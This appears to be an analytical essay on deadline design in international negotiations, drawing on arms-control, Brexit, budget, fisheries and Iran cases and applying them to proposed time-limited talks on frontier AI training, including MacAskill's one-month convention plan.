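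### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed in 2013 to start discussing them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out. In December 2021 its review conference sent the subject back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German news report from that month, says the Swiss delegation complained that countries were abusing the consensus rule, while the United States said it preferred a non-binding text.

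UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but he had no vote in the convention and could not penalize states for missing the deadline. Before the next review conference, in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules by leaving open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

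At the conference, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the participants settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The five-day meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. As deadlines usually do, this one seems to have led delegates to agree on wording they could all accept just before the meeting closed. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) describes the result, a two-year mandate for the experts to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states can vote.

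The states that opposed binding rules may not have been stalling in the strict sense. A stalling party tends to find a new objection after each concession, but the United States held the same position, still resisting a binding treaty five years after saying it preferred something weaker. It seems more likely that no binding treaty would satisfy everyone. The delay still benefits these governments, since they can develop the weapons while the experts draft, and another deadline in the same body is unlikely to change that.

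### Finishing the treaty somewhere else

States unhappy with the same convention have twice negotiated a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996, the convention's members agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every state to sign a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States at first preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, but negotiations on landmines never began there.

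Austria drafted a text, and the final negotiations opened in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the mines that protected South Korea. It could not block the text, only offer to join in return for the changes. The other states refused them, the United States withdrew, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

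Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006 the members of the convention failed to agree to negotiate a ban. In February 2007, at a conference in Oslo, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. They and others adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December.

These were in effect walk-away rules. The willing states had a date, a stated action and an alternative that they preferred to waiting. They could also keep their seats in the old forum, where they could now use the consensus rule themselves. In 2011 the United States and other military powers sought a weaker agreement on cluster munitions there, and about 50 states blocked it because it would have permitted weapons that the new treaty banned. Australia's transfer of the test ban treaty to the General Assembly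 was a milder version of walking away, because the consensus body had already negotiated the text.

### Speed without the largest armies

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The remaining states had fewer disagreements, which is partly why they finished so quickly. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stored landmines, and a country that clears mines from its own land benefits whatever Russia does. But Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty because they no longer wanted to do without a weapon that Russia had kept.

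Whether to leave a consensus body depends on how much of the treaty's value would survive without the absent states. Suppose the full treaty is worth 50 to each willing state, a coalition treaty is worth 30, and each month without either costs 2. If a coalition could finish in 14 months, its members should prefer it unless they expect the full treaty within

14 + (50 − 30) ÷ 2 = 24 months.

Landmine campaigners had no reason to expect the full treaty that soon. If the coalition treaty were worth only 5, waiting up to 36.5 months for the full one would be better. The calculation leaves out what states did in practice, which was to sign with other willing states and keep talking to everyone. It also assumes that the full treaty is certain to come, which makes waiting look better than it is.

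### Easy subjects and firm dates

Governments may choose firm dates when they already expect to succeed, so the contrast between the 14 months that the landmine ban took and the 13 years spent on autonomous weapons does not show that Axworthy's deadline worked. Suppose there are ten easy subjects, on which talks succeed 80% of the time, and ten hard ones, on which they succeed 20% of the time, whatever the timetable. If governments set firm dates for eight of the easy subjects and two of the hard ones, talks with firm dates would succeed 68% of the time and the others 32%, even though the dates had no effect.

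Axworthy and Norway probably set deadlines for talks that were already likely to succeed. About 50 states had endorsed the aim of a ban when Axworthy set his date, and the 46 states in Norway's group had to accept the end-of-2008 deadline to join. Many armies could do without landmines, and campaigners could easily show voters the wounds that mines caused. The states most likely to object had stayed away or lost the power to block. The bias can also run the other way, since the mediators in Pinfari's study set deadlines when talks are already in trouble.

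Comparing talks on the same subject removes some of this difficulty. Landmines were equally hard to negotiate in May 1996, when the consensus body produced only restrictions, and in September 1997, when the Oslo conference produced a ban. Both talks had a closing date, so the date alone can't explain the difference. The voting rule and the list of participants changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it suggests that they mattered more than the timetable. The cluster munitions talks fit the same pattern.

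### A coalition without the United States or China

A limit on frontier AI training would lose most of its value if a great power stayed out, unlike a ban on mines, which would still keep much of its value.

A coalition that included the United States but not China could still agree on how to inspect large data centres, require its developers to report accidents and coordinate controls on chip exports. It could also slow its own training. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so if the members wanted to keep at least three, they could give up about four months of progress in total, plus any time they gained by slowing China down, but they would need China's agreement for a longer pause.

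A coalition with China but not the United States would be weaker, because the United States would extend its lead and the members would have fewer ways to restrict its supply of chips. China would have little reason to join unless it thought its own training was dangerous regardless of what the United States did.

A coalition without the United States or China could not limit frontier training directly, but some possible members control key parts of the chip supply. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. In principle, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could threaten to restrict supplies to slow both countries. But Taiwan depends on American support for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the threat would be hard to believe.

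Such a coalition could more realistically do the slow technical work in advance. Drafting and testing rules for large data centres took four months in the earlier schedule. If other governments had already done this, the two leaders could spend less of a freeze on definitions and more of it negotiating the terms that divided them. The coalition could begin without permission, and neither leader could veto its draft, though both could ignore it.

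## Deciding what happens when the date passes

Governments that miss a deadline usually give themselves another one. This can save a treaty that needs a few more days, but if governments expect an extension, the original date puts much less pressure on them to agree. The people designing the talks therefore have to decide in advance what will happen if the date passes without an agreement, and who can change that decision.

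### What an expected extension does to the last day

In the 60/40 example, each side concedes on the last day with probability (40 − *d*) ÷ (50 − *d*), where *d* is what it gets if neither concedes. If the talks really end that day and each side gets 0 without a deal, both hold out 4% of the time.

Suppose now that both sides think the date will hold with probability *q*. Otherwise the talks continue, which is worth 40 to each side, as open-ended talks were. Reaching the date without a deal is then worth 0 × *q* + 40 × (1 − *q*) on average, so *d* = 40(1 − *q*). Each side concedes with probability

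40*q* ÷ (10 + 40*q*) = 4*q* ÷ (1 + 4*q*),

and both hold out with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 4*q*)².

| Chance that the date holds (*q*) | Chance that each side concedes | No deal on the date | Talks end for good | Average result for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 4% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 11% | 6% | 46.7 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 51% | 5% | 42.9 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 40 |

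When parties doubt that a deadline is final, the usual result is more talks. Such a deadline also permanently ends slightly more negotiations than one everyone believes, because some parties gamble on an extension and don't get one.

The fourth column assumes that the parties judge *q* correctly. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the date will hold, and it does, the talks fail 51% of the time. Enforcing a deadline is therefore much more dangerous when the parties didn't take it seriously.

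### Five rules for the day after

The table applies five possible rules to the same dispute, assuming the parties believe each rule will be enforced. The penalty and the value of the partial deal are invented.

| Rule | What no deal on the date is worth to each side | Chance of no deal on the date |
|---|---|---|
| The talks end automatically | 0 | 4% |
| The parties can extend by unanimous vote | 40, because both would vote for more time | 100% |
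| The parties get one extra month, then a hard end | 46 | 100% |
| The talks continue, but each side pays a penalty of 20 | 20 | 11% |
| The talks continue, but an earlier partial deal worth 20 to each side expires | 20 | 11% |

Under a unanimity rule, any party can refuse more time, but this protects the deadline only if at least one party would rather let the talks end. Here both parties prefer 40 to 0, so both would vote to extend.

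A guaranteed extra month moves the deadline. Each party can expect 48 on average at the second date, or 46 after losing 2 to the delay, so neither will accept 40 at the first. The extension therefore has to be hard to get. A chair might grant it only when the parties have agreed the rest of the text and can name the one point still open. If the two sides in the example saw only a one in ten chance of qualifying, the chance of no deal on the first date would be 5%, close to the 4% if the talks ended automatically.

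A penalty of 20 puts as much pressure on the parties as a 50% chance that the talks will end, without the risk of ending them. But it has to apply to both sides, and they have to believe they can't cancel it.

### Britain's exit from the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's main treaty gives a departing state two years to negotiate, after which it leaves with or without a deal. The date can move only if the departing state and all the other members agree. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017, so it was due to leave on 29 March 2019.

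The negotiators finished a withdrawal agreement in November 2018, but the House of Commons rejected it. The Institute for Government's *Article 50 extension* describes the three extensions that followed. On 21 March 2019 EU leaders offered Britain a short extension tied to a single open point, MPs' approval of the deal. It would last until 22 May if they approved it and until 12 April if they didn't. MPs rejected the deal for the third time, and Prime Minister Theresa May asked for more time.

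EU governments disagreed about how long an extension to give Theresa May. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the EU's chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, wanted only a few weeks or months, because they thought the British would not decide what they wanted until they faced leaving without a deal. According to the Centre for European Reform (2019), most governments believed a long extension would work better, because it would make the MPs who most wanted to leave fear losing Brexit altogether.

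In April, the European Council (2019), which consists of the EU's national leaders, gave Britain until 31 October. The extension would end early if Britain ratified the deal, or if it failed to hold elections to the European Parliament in May. The Council also ruled out reopening the withdrawal agreement. A few days later the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, warned that Britain should not expect another extension, DW reported.

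Neither the ban on reopening the text nor the warning held. Boris Johnson replaced May and promised to leave on 31 October with or without a deal. In September Parliament passed a law requiring him to request an extension if, by 19 October, MPs had approved neither a deal nor leaving without one. Britain and the EU agreed on a revised protocol for Northern Ireland, which EU leaders endorsed on 17 October, two weeks before the deadline. MPs withheld their approval until they had passed the detailed legislation, so Johnson had to request the extension. The European Council (2019) granted it until 31 January 2020 and again prohibited any reopening of the text. Johnson won a majority in a December election, and Britain left with a deal on 31 January, ten months late.

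Many people had expected the first Brexit extension. Encompass' *The real Brexit deadline is not when you think* argued that EU leaders were unlikely to sacrifice a finished deal to a date they could move. Kaletsky, in *How EU leaders can prevent a no-deal brexit*, wrote that officials on both sides were already planning for more time but would not admit it, because they thought the deadline gave them leverage.

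The deadline also put pressure on the wrong people. By then the main dispute was among British MPs, some of whom hoped to leave the EU without a deal and others to stay in it. Each extension let both groups keep hoping. The Institute for Government argued that the approaching date let May's government avoid seeking a compromise in Parliament, because the government could threaten each group with the outcome that group most disliked. The election probably did more to end the deadlock than any of the four dates. Talks on frontier training could have the same problem if the negotiators finished on time but the US Senate refused to ratify the agreement.

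### The American budget committee of 2011

In August 2011 the US Congress set up a committee to reduce the government's deficit. It had six members from each party and needed seven votes to approve a plan. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans generally wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats.

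The committee had until 23 November to agree on a plan. Congress had promised to vote on any plan quickly and without amendments, so whatever the members agreed on had a good chance of becoming law. On 21 November the two chairs announced that the committee had failed to reach an agreement.

One reason was that the cuts would not begin until January 2013, more than 13 months after the committee's deadline. An election would come in between, and each party could hope to win it and rewrite the law. In the 60/40 example, a penalty of 20 with an even chance of being cancelled counts for only 10, which raises the chance of no deal from 11% to 25%.

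The penalty of automatic cuts also spared what each party cared about most. Republicans wanted to avoid tax increases, and the penalty included none. Democrats wanted to protect the large benefit programmes. The law exempted Social Security pensions and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and limited the cuts to Medicare, which covers older people. Each party could therefore prefer the penalty to accepting the other's terms.

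Congress delayed the cuts, but they took effect in March 2013. A budget deal that December reduced them for the following two years. The cuts saved some of the money the committee was supposed to find, but without any agreement on how best to save it.

In talks on frontier training, one possible penalty for missing a deadline is to cut the number of chips each party is permitted every time a freeze is extended. If the parties wrote this into the rules at the start, the cut could take effect on the day the deadline was missed. They would need to set its size carefully, because cutting by an equal percentage takes more chips from the leader, while cutting by an equal number could leave the follower with almost none.

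### A fisheries agreement that can expire

In June 2022, after about two decades of talks, members of the World Trade Organization agreed to prohibit subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overexploited stocks and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. They could not agree on the larger question of subsidies that help fleets grow too big and catch too much, so they left it for later.

WTO members added an expiry clause to their partial deal on fisheries subsidies to stop it from becoming permanent by default. If members have not adopted comprehensive rules within four years of the agreement taking effect, it terminates immediately unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, so the deadline is 15 September 2029.

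All members sit on the General Council, which normally decides by consensus, so one member could block the wider rules and then block the decision to save the existing ones. This makes the expiry date harder to move than the date for Britain's exit, although members that want to keep the agreement will probably press hard on any member that tries to let it lapse.

The threat works only on governments that value what would expire. India was a leading opponent of the drafts on overfishing and had not accepted the existing agreement when that agreement took effect. It would lose much less if the agreement expired than a country that had changed its laws to comply and wanted its competitors to do the same. The clause may therefore put the most pressure on the countries that already want the wider rules.

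Nobody will know whether the clause works until 2029. A similar clause for AI might end an early agreement on inspecting large data centres unless governments agreed on training limits within two years. If they failed, they would lose the inspections just as the unrestricted AI race resumed. It would be safer to let a less important benefit expire, such as access to foreign computing power.

### Sixty days for Iran

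In early 2025 President Trump sent Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a letter that reportedly gave him two months to conclude a nuclear deal. The talks that followed, chronicled by the United States Institute of Peace, began on 12 April with Oman as mediator. Two months from the letter would have been early May, but 60 days from the first meeting was 11 June.

The American demand was as unclear as the date. In mid-April the chief American negotiator, Steve Witkoff, said Iran would have to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, the level used for power stations. A day later he said it would have to stop enriching altogether. The two sides met five times by 23 May and scheduled another round for 15 June. Because that round fell after the 60 days, Iran had some reason to think the date would move.

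On 13 June Israel attacked nuclear and military sites across Iran. Trump wrote that he had given Iran a 60-day ultimatum and that this was "day 61". Euronews' *Trump says Iran has second chance to come to nuclear deal* (2025) reported that the White House denied any part in the operation, although unnamed American officials said the government had known about it in advance. On 21 June the United States bombed three of Iran's nuclear sites.

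The strikes may not have been a planned consequence of the deadline. Israel had its own reasons to attack, and the day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. Still, Trump publicly linked the attack to the deadline, and other governments could reasonably conclude that he might enforce his deadlines. The strikes did heavy damage but brought no agreement. On 2 July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency's inspectors, and its diplomats wanted an assurance that the United States would not attack during future talks.

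The next round of diplomacy gave less reason for confidence. On 26 February 2026, the Omani mediator reported "significant progress" after a meeting in Geneva and said technical talks would continue the following week, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and began a much longer war.

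Trump set more deadlines during the war. On 6 April, Axios' *Iran mediators make last-ditch push for 45-day ceasefire* (2026) reported that mediators were seeking a truce as a ten-day deadline was about to expire. A ceasefire began on 8 April. In June, Trump threatened heavy strikes and cancelled them within hours, saying a deal was close (PBS's *Trump is raising expectations that this time he really will close deal*). By then, Iran had seen him both carry out threats and drop them, so it could not easily tell which deadlines he would enforce.

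### The second 60 days

On 17 June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that declared the war over and allowed at most 60 days to negotiate a final nuclear deal. They could extend this period by mutual consent (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Iran could sell its oil under an American licence that ran until 21 August, in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers.

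The memorandum's rule for what would happen after the deadline was poorly designed. Stuster (2026), in *Ceasefire Without End*, points out that Iran promised ships free passage through the strait only for the 60 days. After that, the memorandum left open the possibility that Iran and Oman would charge them. Iran would lose its oil licence at the deadline but might gain control of the strait, so the deadline put less pressure on Iran than the Americans needed.

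The arrangement barely lasted long enough to test this. About a week after the signing, Iran began firing on ships that used a route outside its control. The United States struck back, and later cancelled the oil licence and restored its blockade of Iranian ports. ABC7 Los Angeles' *60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) reports no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun when the deadline arrived on 17 August.

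Pakistan, which had helped broker the memorandum, hoped for an extension. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump rules out more time for Iran deal talks* (2026) reported that Trump refused one, and Gulf News' *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* said that Iran no longer considered the date relevant. This time a party did veto an extension, though little of the memorandum was left to extend.

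The United States then tried to cut off Iran's remaining trade and resumed its strikes, but Iran's leaders had not given way by early September (Lee, Magdy and Amiri, *Trump turns to a dual economic and military approach*, 2026). At the start of December, Qatar was still trying to revive the talks after a months-long impasse (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026).

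### The harm a firm date can do

A firm deadline can push parties into signing a text that they understand differently. Suppose a vague treaty has an even chance of lasting, and would be worth 50 to each side if it lasted and nothing if it collapsed, for an average of 25. Two governments would refuse it if they could keep talking, at a value of 40 to each, but would sign it if the talks were about to end with nothing. Observers would then consider the deadline a success, at least until the treaty collapsed.

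The June memorandum had this weakness. *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributes the fraying to vague wording that left critical issues to a second phase of talks. The clause on the strait let each government claim its reading was correct, and they were fighting over it within weeks. The pressure to sign had come partly from the oil market. Stuster notes that experts had just warned of a sharp rise in fuel prices as reserves ran down.

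The Brexit deadline may have done similar damage. An analysis from the London School of Economics argues that the deadline pushed the parties toward a hasty agreement, and that British politicians who wanted to leave also feared Brexit might never happen. The Northern Ireland protocol of October 2019 soon caused disputes over checks on goods, and in 2023 the two sides changed how it worked.

A firm deadline can also end talks that were close to success. The Paris climate conference finished one day late, and the Iran talks of 2013 to 2015 needed two more weeks after their last long extension. Ending the talks automatically at the deadline would have prevented both agreements. It is less clear whether the attack of February 2026 also ended talks that were close to success. The mediator was optimistic, but on the day of the Geneva meeting Iranian state television reported that Iran would keep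 enriching uranium and would not send its stockpile abroad. That position fell well short of Trump's demands.

The worst harm is escalation. Backing down damages a leader who has threatened force in public, and it damages him more with each threat he has already dropped. He may then carry out the next one mainly to make people believe him again. The other side retaliates for similar reasons. In AI talks, a government that had promised to resume frontier training on a certain day might do so even if it now thought another month of negotiation would be safer.

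### The case for extensions

Governments set a deadline before they know how hard the work will be, so an extension can be an honest response to what they have learned. Inspectors may find that a method needs another month of trials, or a newly elected government may want to review the text. The earlier calculations based on Damiano and colleagues showed that too short a deadline can be worse than none.

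The loss from an extension is often small compared with the value of a treaty. In the 60/40 example, each side loses 2 from another month of talks, and a treaty is worth 50 on average. If the talks would otherwise end with nothing, an extra month is worthwhile if it offers more than a 4% chance of agreement. Extending may also make the next deadline less believable. If people come to think that deadline has a 50% chance of holding, down from 100%, the average result falls from 48 to 46.7, which adds about 1.3 to the loss. The extension is then worthwhile if the chance of agreement is above about 7%.

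A state that falls behind while its rival keeps training loses more by extending. In the earlier example it lost 5 a month, so it would need about a 13% chance of a deal to justify an extension. That is still a low threshold, so governments nearly always extend, and their promises not to are hard to believe.

Extending is usually sensible once the deadline arrives. Most of the damage comes earlier, when parties hold back because they expect more time. In the first table, each side does worse by 8 when an extension is certain than when everyone believes the deadline. A designer can reduce this loss by deciding at the start which discoveries would justify more time and who would judge whether they had been made. For example, a panel of technical experts could extend the talks after confirming that an inspection method was unfinished, but not on the grounds that two governments still disagreed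 about who should get the better terms.

### Telling a justified extension from stalling

An observer can learn more from the terms of an extension than from the reasons that governments give for it.

| What to check | Suggests a justified extension | Suggests stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Open points | A short written list that has shrunk since the last date | A list that is vague, or has grown |
| Reason for the delay | Something that the parties could not have known when they set the date | A disagreement that has not changed for months |
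| Length | Matches a particular task | Runs to the next convenient meeting or election |
| Terms while the talks continue | Each side gives something up for the extra time | The party asking for time keeps all its benefits |
| Previous extensions | The parties did what they had promised to do with them | They used the time for something else |

By these tests, the third extension of Britain's exit deadline was easier to justify than the second. In October 2019 the two sides had a revised text, and the British government had introduced the bill to ratify it. In April they had only a deal that MPs had rejected three times, and no agreed plan for changing anyone's mind. The second extension did lead to a new text, but this was luck, since it took a change of prime minister.

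A list with only one open point does not prove that the parties are nearly finished, because that point may be the one that matters most, as with the annex to the pandemic agreement. A growing list may mean only that the experts have started to examine the details, unless each new item follows a concession.

The other parties can also test whether a request for more time is sincere by offering the time but removing the benefits of delay. If Mohan offered Aruna another month to decide but stopped paying her fee, she would have no reason to wait and would probably sign. In AI talks, the others could offer another month on condition that all frontier training stopped and inspectors could check the largest data centres. A state that wanted time to finish the text should find this easier to accept than one that wanted to keep training a model. Refusal would not prove that a state was stalling,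 because a sincere government might also fear that inspectors would learn its secrets, but the others could then ask what kind of inspection it would allow.

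## The proposals for time-limited talks on frontier AI

As of early December 2026, governments are discussing AI in several forums, but none of these talks is meant to limit frontier training. Some have dates, but none has a stated consequence for missing one. Researchers and campaigners have published more ambitious proposals. One includes a freeze during the talks, another gives powerful states more weight in decisions, and a third has a notice period for leaving, but none combines all three.

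### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with an "incident line" for communicating about accidents. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

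President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes their agreement on human involvement as a major achievement of the trip. It built on a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

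Neither government has announced an end date for the dialogue or said what it would do if the dialogue produced nothing. Their trade talks, however, have a soft deadline. The two governments' tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. If the truce lapses, so does the cap on tariffs. The two governments can therefore set a deadline with a consequence when they want to.

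The American government may not want a deadline for talks on AI. Bessent said that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the government believes this, it has little to lose from open-ended talks while its developers continue training models.

The United States has also used up some of its leverage. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), it restricted China's remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. It could instead have threatened to impose those restrictions if talks failed to produce an AI agreement by a set date. Offering chips as a reward looks less promising too. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. If that continues,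 monthly chip licences would be a weak incentive to agree to a freeze.

### Bridgetown, Manchester and Paris

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. However, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports only a request that states begin discussions, which a government could satisfy by attending one meeting.

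The framework would also be loose. It would give countries a common structure for building their own safety institutions. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Berliner Zeitung report *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the framework.

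Guterres leaves office at the end of December, 11 months before the deadline he chose. The head of GATT staked his own reputation on the 1993 trade deadline, but Guterres's successor would have to take up a deadline that somebody else chose. Governments have also just abandoned another of Guterres's deadlines by giving themselves two more years to draft rules on autonomous weapons.

A week after the Bridgetown summit, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how those risks are managed, and AI should serve the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for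 Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the target date as 27–28 November 2027, at the Manchester summit.

The Manchester summit is the best of the official deadlines. National leaders will attend in person, the host can't easily move the date, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the Miami summit, so governments would have nearly a year to work on a text. The conventional forces treaty of 1990 also had a summit as its deadline, but President Bush had said he would stay away if the treaty wasn't ready. Nobody has set a similar condition for Manchester. If the leaders fail to agree, they will go home and the presidency will pass to another country.

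The G20 also works by consensus, and the United States, its most important member for this purpose, is sceptical. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham seems uneasy about the timetable too. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he admitted the world couldn't wait until November 2027 to act.

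The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, sets no deadline. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it at first, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not. The developers promised to publish what they know about their models' risks, build ways to shut the models down and let qualified outsiders evaluate them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's statement mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions.

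Macron has since argued, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a requirement could matter a great deal to developers with customers in Europe. But France can't impose it on the whole European market alone, and without a starting date, developers have no deadline for deciding whether to accept.

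### Two earlier appeals

Campaigners asked for time limits before governments did. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly. No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

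"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months, though it is sometimes remembered as a plan for exactly six. It set no start date and did not propose talks among states. Developers faced no penalty for ignoring it, and any that paused alone would have fallen behind their competitors.

In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and on ways to enforce the ban. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement. The closest they have come is the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions, which has no announced means of enforcement and involves only two states. In late November, Guterres was still asking governments to start discussing a much looser framework.

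The red lines call had little chance of working as a deadline. The people who set the date were not parties to any negotiation, the states had not agreed on a forum, and a government lost nothing by letting the date pass. The call may have had other effects, such as giving sympathetic governments something to cite.

### A one-month convention

The most detailed plan for time-limited talks comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who published it in January 2026 as a working note for Forethought, a research organisation. MacAskill is concerned with an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress so much that governments face many new dangers within months or a few years. The plan has three steps:

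1. A panel of experts declares that AI has reached a threshold that marks the start of this period. Benchmarks of AI ability, investment figures and economic data guide the panel, but the experts decide.
2. The United States, which has promised this in advance, pauses frontier AI development for one month.
3. During that month it hosts a convention to draft treaties. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

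MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI could seize control and before any country becomes too strong for others to threaten. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see the danger for themselves and AI can help the negotiators think.

Besides limits on AI itself, MacAskill's agenda for the talks includes the spread of superintelligent systems, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings. He proposes that delegates draft a series of treaties, which is sensible given what happened to the Doha trade round. If each of ten subjects had an independent 4% chance of failure, a single package would fail about 34% of the time, while at least nine of ten separate treaties would usually succeed.

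MacAskill answers seven objections, two of which concern American interests. One is that the United States is ahead and so has little reason to pause. The other is that soon after the convention it might be too powerful for any treaty to bind. To the first, he replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal American models, cut off the country's supplies or attack it pre-emptively. He adds that political leaders may find the intelligence explosion alarming, since they hold power now and can't be sure of keeping it. To the second, he replies that the United States might keep its word voluntarily, or the treaties could require further development to take place in an international project. The point about attack and theft seems the strongest of these. A promise to keep a treaty voluntarily is much weaker, and other governments would probably discount it.

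One objection is that the convention will meet too late if AI progress takes off within days, and that ordinary politics can cope if it takes years. MacAskill expects something in between, and suggests scheduling the pause to start as soon as the panel declares the threshold. Another objection is that if the American lead were only a few months, a month might be too much to give up. He accepts that the plan could fail for this reason, but expects the lead to be long enough.

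Based on the figures in Finke's paper, the loss to the United States from a pause looks bearable. Starting with a seven-month lead, it would lose one month of that lead if China ignored the pause completely, and about a week if China joined but secretly trained at a quarter of its normal speed.

Another objection is that a pause gives countries that are behind an extra month to steal model weights. MacAskill thinks they would gain more from taking part. He also considers whether the plan is redundant, because leaders who see the intelligence explosion coming will act anyway and the rest will refuse to pause. He replies that advocates can make it more likely that leaders see the explosion coming.

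The remaining objection is that the plan is only a sketch and that grand schemes for world order tend to be powerless, as the League of Nations was. In response, MacAskill points to four narrower treaties that worked: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. But all four took much longer than a month to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol took about nine months, after governments agreed on a framework in 1985, and the other three took between about three years and more than a decade.

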